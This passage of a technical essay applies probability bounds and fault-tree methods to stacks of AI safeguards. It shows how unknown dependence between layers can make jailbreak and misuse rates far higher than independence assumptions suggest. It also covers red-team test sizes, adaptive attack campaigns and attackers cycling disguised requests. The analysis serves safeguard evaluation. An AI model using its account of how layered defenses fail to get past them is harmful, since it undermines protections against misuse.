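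More reliable components only allow a longer chain before the guarantee is lost. If each component fails 5% of the time, the worst-case probability that the chain fails reaches 100% at 20 components. With a 1% failure rate, that happens at 100 components. An AI agent that carries out a long task may well take that many steps.

Once the sum of the failure rates passes 100%, adding components no longer increases the factor between the limits, and that factor shrinks as the components get worse. Ten components with a failure rate of 25% give an interval of 25% to 100%, a factor of four. At a failure rate of 50%, the interval is 50% to 100%, a factor of two, even though the system fails at least half the time. An analyst should therefore report both limits, not just their ratio.

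The lower limit is still informative in these cases, and knowing how likely pairs of events are to occur together can bring the upper limit below 100%. Platz gives an example of ten events whose probabilities add up to 141%, the highest being 30%. These probabilities alone show only that the chance of at least one event occurring is between 30% and 100%. When the joint probabilities of all 45 pairs are also known, Hunter's method lowers the upper limit to 91.8%, and a related method by Kounias raises the lower limit to 57.8%.

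### Five hundred attempts

The interval can also be too wide because n is large, even if every rate is tiny. Suppose an attacker makes 500 attempts to get past a stack of safeguards, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is between 0.1% and 50%. The rates are equal and add up to less than 100%, so the upper limit is the full 500 times the lower one. If the attempts were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%.

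Here a case is a whole campaign of 500 attempts, and both limits describe attackers who could exist. At the lower limit, one attacker in 1,000 has a jailbreak that works every time and the rest have nothing that works, so further attempts make no difference to either group. At the upper limit, each attacker has a list of 1,000 disguises for the request, exactly one of which works, and tries them in random order without repeats. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being the right one, and no two attempts can both be right, so the chances add up to exactly 50% over 500 attempts.

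The average number of successes per campaign is 0.5 for both kinds of attacker. That average is always the sum of the rates for each attempt, so the sum would still be the upper limit if the chance of success varied between attempts. But if attackers learn from their failures, later rates will be higher than the first, so testing only first attempts isn't enough to find the sum.

The limits also give a minimum single-attempt success rate from a test of several attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, Gray Swan's 8.5% for 15 attempts on GPT-6 Astra means that chance is at least 8.5% ÷ 15 = 0.57%. Assuming independence gives about 0.6%, which is nearly the lowest rate possible.

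Measuring attempts in batches narrows the interval. Suppose the developer tests batches of 50 attempts and finds that 1% of the batches contain a success. (A rate of 0.1% per attempt would have been compatible with anything from 0.1% to 5% of batches.) A campaign of 500 attempts consists of ten such batches. If the 1% rate holds for each of them, including the later ones, the campaign's probability of success is between 1% and 10%. The measured rate already includes the dependence between attempts in the same batch, so only the dependence between batches remains unknown, and the upper limit is 10 times the lower one instead of 500 times.

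## How wrong the independence assumption can be at each gate

An analyst who assumes independence can underestimate the probability at an AND gate by a large factor, but at an OR gate only by a small one. In the running example, the joint failure rate at the AND gate is 0.04% if the layers fail independently but could be as high as 5%, 125 times as much. At the OR gate, the same three rates give 21.3% under independence and at most 23% under any dependence, 1.08 times as much.

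The independence value can also be too high. The true probability may be zero at the AND gate and 10% at the OR gate, which is less than half the 21.3% that independence gives.

### The AND factor has no ceiling

The upper limit of an AND gate is the lowest failure rate. That rate is also one of the terms in the product, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

upper limit ÷ independence value = 1 ÷ (product of all the rates except the lowest)

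In the running example the factor is 1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.08) = 125, and every further layer increases it. A fourth layer that misses 30% of requests raises it to 417, and one that misses 1% raises it to 2,500. For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, which each fail 10% of the time, the factor is a billion.

Improving the layers also increases the factor. If the developer halves all three failure rates, the upper limit drops from 5% to 2.5%, but the product drops to an eighth of its former value, so the factor rises from 125 to 500. The stack is safer, but a developer who quotes the product now relies more on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

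The error can be large even if the failures are far from nested. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past every layer, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Their overall failure rates are still 5%, 10% and 8%. Of 10,000 requests, that 1% accounts for 100 that get through, and independent failures let through about three more. The joint failure rate is 1.03%, about 26 times the product of the three rates.

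### The OR factor never exceeds 1.58

For an OR gate with n inputs:

upper limit ÷ independence value ≤ 1 ÷ [1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ]

The right-hand side is 1.33 for two inputs, 1.42 for three and 1.49 for five. As the number of inputs grows, it rises towards e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

Goemans and Williamson (1994) proved this in *New 3/4-Approximation Algorithms for the Maximum Satisfiability Problem*, a computer science paper about setting variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. A clause holds if at least one of its conditions does, so it is an OR gate.

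Their proof has two steps. Let S be the upper limit, which is the sum of the rates or 1, whichever is smaller. For a given sum, the probability that no input fails is highest when all the rates are equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Therefore:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≥ 1 − (1 − S/n)ⁿ

The right-hand side is 0 when S = 0 and 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ when S = 1. Its slope never increases as S goes from 0 to 1, so its graph never falls below the straight line between those two points. The independence value is therefore at least S × [1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ], and rearranging gives the result.

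*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the factor approaches 1.58. Each of n events has a probability of 1/n. If no two ever happen together, one of them always happens, so the OR gate's probability is 100%. If they are independent, the gate's probability approaches 63.2% as n grows. A 100-step task with a 1% chance of failure at each step is this example with n = 100. It has a 63.4% chance of failure if the steps are independent, but is certain to fail if no two steps ever fail together.

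The factor is much smaller when the rates add up to well under 100%. Since 1 − p is at most e⁻ᵖ, the independence value is at least 1 − e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of the rates. If the rates add up to 10%, the factor is at most 1.05. If they add up to 50%, as in the campaign of 500 attempts, it is at most 1.27.

A reader who has only a published figure, and not the rates behind it, can still calculate an upper limit for an OR gate. If the gate's probability is q under independence, it is at most −ln(1 − q) under any dependence, so a published 12% could rise to at most 12.8%. A published product for an AND gate is much less informative. If three layers have a product of 0.04%, the lowest of their failure rates, which is the gate's upper limit, could be as high as 7.4%, the cube root of the product. With five layers, it could be 21%.

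### The correlation gap

The OR result is a special case of a more general one. Agrawal and colleagues consider a planner who knows only the probability of each of several events, and whose costs depend on which events happen. They define the **correlation gap** as the highest expected cost under any dependence between the events, divided by the expected cost under independence.

The gap is at most e/(e − 1) if more events never lower the cost and each event adds no more to it when others have already happened. The second condition is called submodularity. An OR gate meets both conditions, because the first failure causes the harm and later ones add nothing. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) credits Calinescu and colleagues with proving this bound in 2007, and Agrawal's group with rediscovering it and naming the gap.

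An AND gate has the opposite pattern, since only the last failure causes the harm. This makes the harm a supermodular function of the failures, and for such functions the gap can grow exponentially with the number of events. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a supplier who must buy capacity before knowing which customers will order. Each of ten customers has a 50% chance of ordering one unit. Capacity for nine units costs 9, capacity for ten costs 12, and being one unit short costs 1,024.

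If the customers decide independently, all ten order once in 1,024 times. Buying capacity for nine then has an expected cost of 10, so it looks like the better choice. But if the customers always order together, all ten order half the time, and the expected cost is 521. The expensive shortfall happens only when all ten order, so it is the output of an AND gate with ten inputs.

The ceiling of 1.58 also applies to some harms that have degrees. Suppose each failure exposes a particular group of servers, and the harm is the number of servers exposed. Each server has its own OR gate, because any one failure that affects it exposes it. Assuming independence understates the probability at each gate by a factor of at most 1.58, so it understates the expected number of exposed servers by at most the same factor.

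Assuming only that each pair of failures is independent doesn't necessarily reduce the worst error. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) shows that the maximum ratio of 4/3 for a single OR gate also holds for all submodular harms of the kind above with four possible failures. An earlier counterexample had shown that the ratio can exceed 4/3 with five, and the paper proves that it can approach 1.58 as the number of failures grows.

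### Opposite errors from the same dependence

With two layers, the probabilities at the two gates always add up to the same number:

Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B)

Any dependence that adds one percentage point at the AND gate therefore subtracts one at the OR gate. With three layers, the total number of failures is still fixed, at 230 per 1,000 requests in the running example, so if more of them fall on the same requests, fewer requests have any failure. This is why nested failures give the highest joint failure rate and the lowest probability at the OR gate.

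The link is weaker with three layers, because two can fail together without the third. The 230 failures could be spread over 115 requests, with exactly two layers failing on each. No request would then defeat all three layers, so the AND gate would be at its lower limit, but the OR gate would be at 115 requests, far below its independence value of 213.

Shared hard cases raise the probability at the AND gate and lower it at the OR gate. When all three layers fail on the same 1% of requests and fail independently on the rest, the joint failure rate rises from 0.04% to 1.03%, while the probability at the OR gate drops from 21.3% to 19.7%. The drop is larger in percentage points but small as a ratio.

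If shared hard cases are the usual form of dependence, as seems likely, assuming independence underestimates a stack's miss rate and overestimates its false-refusal rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that multiplying failure rates overstates the benefit of redundant components that share a model.

The independence assumption then overestimates the risk at the OR gate, which is a cautious error but can be a very large one. For the campaign of 500 attempts, the independence value of 39% is nearly 400 times the lower limit of 0.1%. The ceiling of 1.58 does not limit this kind of error, which can approach a factor of n.

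### Are OR gates less sensitive to dependence?

Engineers have long treated dependence as mainly a problem for AND gates. *Boolean Algebra and Application to Fault Tree Analysis*, a chapter of the US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), says that summing the inputs' probabilities at an OR gate is always conservative, and is very accurate for independent events with probabilities below 10%. For an AND gate, it warns that dependence can make the true probability "significantly greater" than the product of the inputs' probabilities.

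This is good advice about ratios when failures are rare, but the OR gate's interval is often wider in percentage points. If the failure rates add up to no more than 100%, the AND interval is as wide as the lowest rate, and the OR interval is as wide as the sum of all the rates except the highest. These widths are equal for two layers, but the OR interval is wider for three or more layers with non-zero rates. In the running example, the OR interval spans 13 points and the AND interval spans 5.

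The independence value is near the top of the OR interval and near the bottom of the AND interval, so it can be too low by up to 1.7 percentage points at the OR gate and up to 5.0 at the AND gate. An analyst who worries only about underestimating a risk therefore has less reason to worry at the OR gate here, even in percentage points, although the probability itself is more uncertain at that gate.

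The contrast between the ratios depends on the failure rates as well as the gates. All the layers fail unless at least one succeeds, so:

Pr(all layers fail) = 1 − Pr(at least one layer succeeds)

This **complement rule** turns an AND gate for failures into an OR gate for successes. The handbook applies it to a whole tree by replacing every event with its opposite and swapping AND gates and OR gates. The table shows both gates with the running failure rates and with the matching success rates.

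| Gate | Input rates | Independence value | Fréchet limits | Width | Upper limit ÷ independence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 5%, 10%, 8% | 0.04% | 0–5% | 5 points | 125 |
| OR | 95%, 90%, 92% | 99.96% | 95–100% | 5 points | 1.0004 |
| OR | 5%, 10%, 8% | 21.3% | 10–23% | 13 points | 1.08 |
| AND | 95%, 90%, 92% | 78.7% | 77–90% | 13 points | 1.14 |

The top two rows show the miss rate and the catch rate of the same stack. If a developer reports that the stack catches 99.96% of harmful requests when it actually catches 95%, the reported catch rate is only 5% too high in relative terms, but the reported miss rate is too low by a factor of 125. The miss rate is the better measure for catastrophic misuse because the expected number of successful attacks is proportional to it.

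An AND gate isn't always sensitive to dependence. In the bottom row, its factor is only 1.14 because the inputs are very likely, and multiplying by numbers close to 1 changes little.

The OR gate's ceiling holds at any failure rates, but it applies only to the probability that something fails. No such ceiling exists for the probability that nothing fails. In the 100-step task, independence gives a 36.6% chance that every step succeeds, but the true chance could be zero. If three components fail 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, independence gives a 0.04% chance that all three work, but the true chance could be as high as 5%.

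The ceiling can also disappear when a harm requires one event to happen and another not to. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* gives an abstract two-event example with an unbounded gap. In a harm tree, the events might be an attack, which has a 1% chance, and a monitor running, which has a 99% chance. If they are independent, the chance of an attack while the monitor is down is 0.01%. If attacks happen only during outages, it is 1%, or 100 times as high. If the second event is defined as an outage instead, this is an ordinary AND gate with two unlikely inputs.

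### When dependence decides the verdict

A developer often needs to know only whether a probability is below some maximum. In that case, dependence can change the answer only if the maximum lies between the gate's Fréchet limits.

| Gate in the running example | Maximum allowed | Verdict under independence | Verdict under unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 0–5% | 1% | Pass | Undecided |
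| AND, 0–5% | 6% | Pass | Pass |
| OR, 10–23% | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| OR, 10–23% | 22% | Pass | Undecided |
| OR, 10–23% | 15% | Fail | Undecided |
| OR, 10–23% | 9% | Fail | Fail |

If 1% of requests defeat every layer, the joint failure rate is 1.03%, which is above the 1% maximum at the AND gate, so the stack fails. Assuming independence would give a rate of 0.04%, well below the maximum.

At the OR gate, the stack meets a maximum of 25% under any dependence. With a maximum of 22%, it passes under independence and fails if the layers' mistakes are disjoint. Evidence that the mistakes are positively associated would be enough to show that it passes, without an exact measurement of the dependence, because it would lower the upper limit to 21.3%. With a maximum of 15%, assuming independence could lead the developer to reject an acceptable stack, since nested mistakes would give only 10%.

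Many decisions depend on a quantity, such as a cost, rather than on whether a single event happens. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the same approach to such decisions. For each threshold, the method finds the lowest and highest probability that the quantity stays below it, across every dependence compatible with the available information about the inputs. In the paper's illustrative model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave too narrow a range of plausible outcomes.

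Agrawal and colleagues suggest using the correlation gap to decide how much to spend on learning about correlations. The later journal version, *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization*, concludes that independence is an acceptable approximation for many planning problems where the loss from ignoring correlations has a small upper bound. But the size of the gap can mislead when a safeguard has a fixed maximum failure rate. The gap is a factor of 125 at the AND gate, yet if the maximum is 6%, no measurement of dependence could change whether the stack passes. At the OR gate the gap is a factor of only 1.08, but if the maximum is 22%, a measurement could change the result.

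## Three to five layers with uncertain failure rates

A developer rarely knows a layer's failure rate exactly. A small test might show only that it is between 5% and 18%, or an expert might say it is "about 10%". This **rate uncertainty** is distinct from unknown dependence, but both widen the interval at a gate. Unknown dependence matters far more than rate uncertainty at an AND gate, while rate uncertainty often matters more at an OR gate.

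### The limits when each rate has a range

Suppose that layer i has a failure rate somewhere between lᵢ and uᵢ. For n layers, the limits are:

AND gate: max(0, l₁ + … + lₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(all n layers fail) ≤ min(u₁, …, uₙ)

OR gate: max(l₁, …, lₙ) ≤ Pr(at least one layer fails) ≤ min(1, u₁ + … + uₙ)

These are the formulas for exact rates, with the lower rates used in the lower limits and the upper rates in the upper limits. This works because raising a layer's failure rate never reduces any of the limits. All four limits can still occur. For example, the upper limit at the AND gate occurs if every layer fails at its upper rate and the failures are nested.

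In the running example, the three rates were 5%, 10% and 8%. If the developer knows only that the rates lie within 4–6%, 7–14% and 6–11%, the AND interval widens from 0–5% to 0–6%, and the OR interval from 10–23% to 7–31%. The AND upper limit is the smallest of the three upper rates, while the OR upper limit is their sum and so includes the uncertainty in all three.

According to Ferson and Sentz in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, Hailperin extended Boole's approach to ranges of probabilities. He showed that calculating the best possible limits for a whole expression generally requires linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows. The formulas above are enough for a single gate.

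If each upper rate is r times its lower rate, the OR gate's upper limit is at most n × r times its lower limit. This is because the upper rates add up to r times the sum of the lower rates, and the sum of the lower rates is at most n times the largest lower rate, which is the gate's lower limit. With exact rates, r is 1 and the factor is n, as before.

The substitution also works for a whole tree of AND gates and OR gates if the failures are independent, because an extra failure can never prevent the top event. In some real systems, an extra failure can prevent it. *Estimating Probability of Failure of a Complex System Based on Partial Information*, by Jacob, Dubois and colleagues, describes a system that checks its sensors statistically. One faulty sensor can go undetected and bring the system down, but if all the sensors fail, the check detects the problem and a backup takes over. A stack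 of safeguards could have the same property if losing one classifier went unnoticed but losing all of them shut the service down.

For a component like this, the highest failure rate may not give the highest risk. Jacob and colleagues show that, when failures are independent, trying both ends of the component's range is enough. With k such components, that means trying 2ᵏ combinations, which is practical only if k is small.

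### Three, four and five equal layers

Each layer in this hypothetical stack has a central failure rate of 10%, but the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The independence values use the central rates, and the limits allow for both rate uncertainty and unknown dependence.

| Layers | AND, independence value | AND, limits | OR, independence value | OR, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0–20% | 27.1% | 5–60% |
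| 4 | 0.01% | 0–20% | 34.4% | 5–80% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0–20% | 41.0% | 5–100% |

Each new layer cuts the AND gate's independence value to a tenth, but the limits don't change. With five layers, the upper limit is 20,000 times the independence value.

At the OR gate, each new layer adds 20 percentage points to the upper limit. The upper rates are four times the lower ones, so the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit is the full n × r in every row, which is 12 for three layers, 16 for four and 20 for five.

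### Separating the two sources of width

The next table shows the upper value at each gate when only one source of uncertainty is present. In the "rates only" columns, the failures are independent, but each rate could be as high as 20%. In the "dependence only" columns, every rate is exactly 10%, but the dependence is unknown.

| Layers | AND, rates only | AND, dependence only | AND, both | OR, rates only | OR, dependence only | OR, both |
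|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 20% | 48.8% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10% | 20% | 59.0% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 10% | 20% | 67.2% | 50% | 100% |

With five layers at the AND gate, rate uncertainty alone raises the upper value from 0.001% to 0.032%, a factor of 32. Dependence alone raises it to 10%, a factor of 10,000. At the OR gate, rate uncertainty has the larger effect, raising the upper value from 41.0% to 67.2%, while dependence alone raises it to 50%.

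Errors in the failure rates change the result at the AND gate much more if the analyst assumes the layers are independent. Under independence, doubling all five rates multiplies the product by 2⁵, or 32. Under unknown dependence, it only doubles the upper limit, from 10% to 20%, because that limit equals a single layer's rate, so errors in the five rates don't compound.

If five layers fail independently, with failure rates as low as 5%, the lower bound on the probability is about 0.00003% for the AND gate and 22.6% for the OR gate. If the dependence between layers is also unknown, these bounds fall to 0% and 5%.

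A developer can use this comparison to decide what to study first. Suppose the five true rates are all 10%. Measuring them exactly would halve the AND gate's upper limit, from 20% to 10%. Showing that the failures are independent would reduce it to 0.032%, even if the rates remained uncertain. At the OR gate, exact rates would lower the upper limit from 100% to 50%, while independence would lower it only to 67.2%.

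Dependence is harder to measure than failure rates. Jacob and colleagues describe this problem in aircraft maintenance, where engineers see too few failures of each component to estimate its rate accurately, and even fewer failures of two components together. The same is true of safeguards that rarely miss a request.

More precise rates may still settle a decision. If the developer must keep the joint failure rate below 15%, an interval of 0–20% is too wide to show whether the stack passes. Exact rates of 10% would narrow the interval to 0–10%, so the stack would pass. If the maximum is 1%, that narrower interval would still be too wide to settle the decision.

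### A stack with unequal layers

Real layers are unlikely to be equally good. The rates below are also hypothetical, and all refer to the same set of harmful requests. The miss rate for account monitoring is the share of those requests that come from accounts it has not stopped. The miss rate for identity screening is the share that come from users who passed it.

| Layer | Central miss rate | Range |
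|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 20% | 10–40% |
| Input classifier | 10% | 5–20% |
| Output classifier | 5% | 2–10% |
| Account monitoring | 30% | 15–60% |
| Identity screening | 50% | 30–80% |

The developer starts with the first three layers and then adds the other two. The AND gate gives the share of harmful requests that every layer misses. The OR gate gives the share that at least one layer misses, which would be the miss rate if the stack blocked a request only when every layer flagged it.

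| Stack | AND, independence value | AND, limits | OR, independence value | OR, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three layers | 0.1% | 0–10% | 31.6% | 10–70% |
| With account monitoring | 0.03% | 0–10% | 52.1% | 15–100% |
| With identity screening as well | 0.015% | 0–10% | 76.1% | 30–100% |

The output classifier alone sets the AND gate's upper limit, which stays at 10% when the last two layers are added. The first three layers and the three equal layers have the same independence value of 0.1%, but the first three have half the upper limit because one of them is reliably better than the other two.

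To lower the upper limit, the developer should test the output classifier further. If more tests narrow its range from 2–10% to 3–6%, the limit falls to 6%. Narrowing the input classifier's range from 5–20% to 8–12% would leave the limit at 10%.

A promising new layer can also leave the limit unchanged, because the layer with the lowest upper rate sets the limit, and that may not be the layer with the lowest central estimate. Suppose a new classifier has a central miss rate of 3%, the lowest in the stack, but a brief test leaves a range of 0.5–15%. Its upper rate is above the output classifier's 10%, so it can't lower the limit unless more testing brings its upper rate below 10%.

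At the OR gate, better measurements of any of the first three layers would help, and the measurement of refusal training has the most room for improvement. Its failure rate contributes 40 of the 70 percentage points in the upper limit. Narrowing its range from 10–40% to 15–25% would change the three-layer interval from 10–70% to 15–55%.

### Where the ranges come from

If a layer misses some of the requests in a test, standard statistical methods give a range for its miss rate. Ten misses in 100 requests give a 95% range of 4.9% to 17.6%, close to the 5–20% in the tables. With 100 misses in 1,000 requests, the range is 8.2% to 12.0%.

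The ratio between the upper and lower ends of the range depends mostly on the number of misses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, where four of 328 test prompts led to a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% range for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The upper end is about nine times the lower end, even though the test was larger than the 100-request example. Safeguards that rarely fail therefore tend to have wide ranges relative to their failure rates. In *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, Troffaes and Coolen say that analysts often know the failure probabilities in a fault tree only to within a factor of 10 or more.

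If the layer misses nothing, the lower end is zero and the test gives only an upper bound. A layer that misses 1% of requests has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, of catching all 299 in a random sample, and a worse layer has a lower probability. That is why 299 clean trials are enough to support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n clean trials give an upper bound of:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

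Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being bounded, so a bound of 0.01% takes 29,956 trials without a failure, about 100 times as many as a bound of 1%.

A clean test doesn't mean the harm rate is zero, or even close to it. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The developer should therefore report the upper bound on the rate, which is 0.57% for 520 clean trials.

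These calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the stated set of cases. But test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a layer that catches one prompt in a family will probably catch the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so a test of 299 prompts counts as about 157. If the layer catches every prompt, the test supports an upper bound on its failure rate of roughly 1.9% instead of 1%. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

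The analyst also needs to know what counts as one trial. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the four cases are prompts, not responses. The analyst therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, from the published figures. For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last response. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the range much too narrow.

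Before a system has a failure record, the range may have to come from experts. Jacob and colleagues interpret an estimate such as "about 1%" as a set of nested ranges, from a wide one the expert is sure of to narrower ones they are less sure of. An analyst can calculate the gate's limits for each range, which shows how much the result depends on trusting the narrower ones.

### Choosing the lowest bound after testing

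The AND gate's upper limit is the lowest of the layers' upper failure rates, so a developer may test every layer and use the best result. This biases the limit downward, because the best result may be due to luck.

Suppose five layers each miss exactly 10% of requests, and the developer tests each one on a different random sample of 100. The lowest of the five observed rates will average about 6.6%. If the failures are nested, the joint failure rate is 10%, so the lowest observed rate would usually be too low to serve as an upper limit on it.

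Economists have the same problem when they combine several estimated bounds on one quantity. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) shows that the estimated interval tends to be much too narrow. The paper corrects this by adjusting each estimate for its precision before choosing the tightest. For upper bounds, this means adding a multiple of each estimate's standard error to the estimate, then taking the lowest result.

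Adding two standard errors to each layer's observed miss rate can change which layer provides the limit. Suppose one layer misses 7 of 100 requests and another misses 800 of 10,000. The first has the lower observed rate, 7% against 8%, but the adjusted rates are about 12.1% for the first and 8.5% for the second, so the developer should take the limit from the second layer.

For clean tests, the developer can use a simpler correction, the Bonferroni rule, which Srivastava includes in R-BED. A 95% upper bound can be too low in up to 5% of tests. The rule adds up these error probabilities, so with five layers, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 25%. Testing each layer at 99% confidence reduces its error probability to at most 1% and keeps the total to at most 5%. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

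| Number of layers to choose from | Confidence for each layer | Clean trials per layer | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen before testing | 95% | 299 | 299 |
| 3 | 98.33% | 408 | 1,224 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 437 | 1,748 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 | 2,295 |

If each of the five layers passes all 459 of its trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the AND gate's probability is at most 1% and the OR gate's is at most 5%. The OR gate's upper limit is the sum of all five bounds, so the correction applies even though the developer isn't choosing among them.

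The AND gate requires much less testing if the developer chooses one layer in advance. The developer tests that layer on 299 requests, and if it catches them all, the result limits the joint failure rate to 1%, however the other layers perform. The chosen layer may miss a request and fail the test when another layer would have passed.

A developer can also avoid the correction by running every layer on the same 299 random requests. If any one layer catches all of them, the whole stack has caught them too. If the joint failure rate were 1% or more, the stack would catch all 299 at most 5% of the time, however many layers there are to choose from. But the developer still needs the correction to claim that the chosen layer itself misses fewer than 1% of requests.

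Testing every layer on the same requests can also show that none of those requests gets past the whole stack, even if every layer misses some of them. Separate tests of the same size could not show this.

### Two levels of dependence

Ferson and Sentz distinguish dependence between the events in a fault tree from dependence between the data sets used to estimate the events' probabilities. Independence between the events doesn't imply independence between the data sets, or vice versa.

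Suppose one red team tested all five layers. If real attackers are more skilled than the team, all five estimated miss rates may be too low, even if the layers fail on unrelated requests. Conversely, if five teams each tested one layer, their errors could be unrelated even though the layers all fail on the same requests.

The two levels affect the result separately. Suppose each layer's true miss rate is either 5% or 20%, with equal probability. A separate coin toss determines each layer's rate if the errors in the estimates are unrelated, but one toss determines all five rates if the estimates all come from the same red team. The table gives the average joint failure rate for each combination.

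| | A separate toss for each layer | One toss for all five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 0.0031% | 0.016% |
| Failures nested | 5.5% | 12.5% |

In the top row, separate tosses give an average joint failure rate of 0.125⁵, because each layer's rate averages 12.5%. One toss gives the average of 0.05⁵ and 0.20⁵, which is about five times as high. In the bottom row, the joint failure rate is the lowest of the five layers' rates. It is 20% half the time with one toss, but only 1 time in 32 with separate tosses, because all five must come up high.

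Nested failures matter much more here than shared errors in the estimates. But even with good evidence that the failures were independent, an analyst who treated the estimates as unrelated could underestimate the average joint rate by a factor of five.

At the OR gate, shared errors have a small effect in the opposite direction. If the layers fail independently, the average probability that at least one fails falls from 48.7% with separate tosses to 44.9% with one toss.

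Nuclear risk analysts call this second level of dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. It can arise when they use the same data to estimate the failure rates of several identical valves. If two valves share an unknown failure rate p, and their failures are otherwise independent, the probability that both fail is the average of p². This exceeds the square of the average of p by the variance of p, so multiplying the averages underestimates the probability of joint failure, and the error grows as analysts become less certain about p. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US nuclear regulator, covers the correlation, and EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, also gives guidance on it.

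The interval method needs no assumption about this second level of dependence. Its upper values already cover the case where every rate is at the top of its range, whether or not one red team produced all the estimates. However, an analyst who replaces the ranges with probability distributions has to specify how the rates vary together. Iskandar notes that estimates from the same study may be correlated.

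But even the interval method fails if the ranges are wrong. If the red team wrote all its prompts in English, and every layer fails more often in other languages, testing ten times as many English prompts would only narrow the ranges around failure rates that are too low. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test on one set of requests puts no limit on the harm rate for another set unless something links the two.

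Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

Troffaes and Coolen allow for this kind of selection in a system that fails only if both of its components fail. Suppose component A fails in 50 of 1,000 tests and component B fails in 100 of another 1,000, and nobody records both components in the same test. If the tests could have been selected in any way, all 150 failures might have been joint failures. The system's failure probability could then be as high as 150 in 2,000, or 7.5%, ignoring a small allowance for prior uncertainty.

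The interval's upper end of 7.5% is higher than the Fréchet limit of 5%, because that limit requires A's 5% rate to apply to the same cases as B's rate. Testing each component ten times as often would leave the interval at 0–7.5% if the failure rates stayed the same. If the analyst tests both components together and records whether both fail, the interval narrows towards a single value as the number of tests grows.

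## Trees that combine both gates

Most harm trees have several levels, and the output of one gate is an input to the next. An analyst can find limits on the probability of the top event by working up from the bottom, calculating the Fréchet limits of each gate and using them as the input range for the gate above.

Suppose attackers can misuse a model by three routes. The first is a chat service with three safeguard layers, which fail against 5%, 10% and 8% of attackers. The second is a coding agent with two layers, which fail against 10% and 20%. The third is a copy of the model without safeguards, which 1% of attackers obtain. Every attacker tries all three routes, and one success is enough for harm.

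| Part of the tree | Gate | Independence value | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | AND | 0.04% | 0–5% |
| Coding agent | AND | 2% | 0–10% |
| Unguarded copy | None | 1% | 1% |
| Top event | OR | 3.0% | 1–16% |

The top event's lower limit is the highest of the three routes' lower limits, and its upper limit is the sum of their upper limits.

Nearly all of the 15-point width comes from unknown dependence at the AND gates. If the layers within each route failed independently and only the dependence between routes were unknown, the interval would be 2% to 3.04%. If the routes were independent and only the dependence between layers within each route were unknown, it would be 1% to 15.4%.

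Assuming independence also changes which parts of the tree look important. The chat service contributes almost nothing to the independence value of 3.0%, but up to 5 of the 16 percentage points in the upper limit. Halving either of the coding agent's failure rates lowers the independence value to 2.0%, but the upper limit falls, from 16% to 11%, only when the 10% rate is halved.

### Why the limits are exact when no event repeats

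Both limits on the probability of the top event can occur. Out of 1,000 attackers, numbers 1 to 50 could beat every layer of the chat service, numbers 51 to 150 could beat both layers of the coding agent, and numbers 151 to 160 could have the unguarded copy. Then 160 attackers, or 16%, succeed. At the lower limit, the layers of each guarded route fail against different attackers, so only the ten with the unguarded copy, or 1%, succeed.

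The same reasoning applies to taller trees. The analyst first arranges the failures inside each route to reach that route's limit. The analyst can then renumber the attackers within a route to choose which ones succeed, without changing how the failures inside it overlap. The routes can therefore overlap as much or as little as needed to reach the limit at the gate above, and the analyst can repeat this step at every level.

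This works only if no event appears twice in the tree. If one layer guarded both the chat service and the coding agent, renumbering the attackers in one route would also change the other route.

### When an event appears twice

Suppose an attacker needs a verified account (A) and then a jailbreak for either the chat service (B) or the coding agent (C). The tree is:

(A and B) or (A and C)

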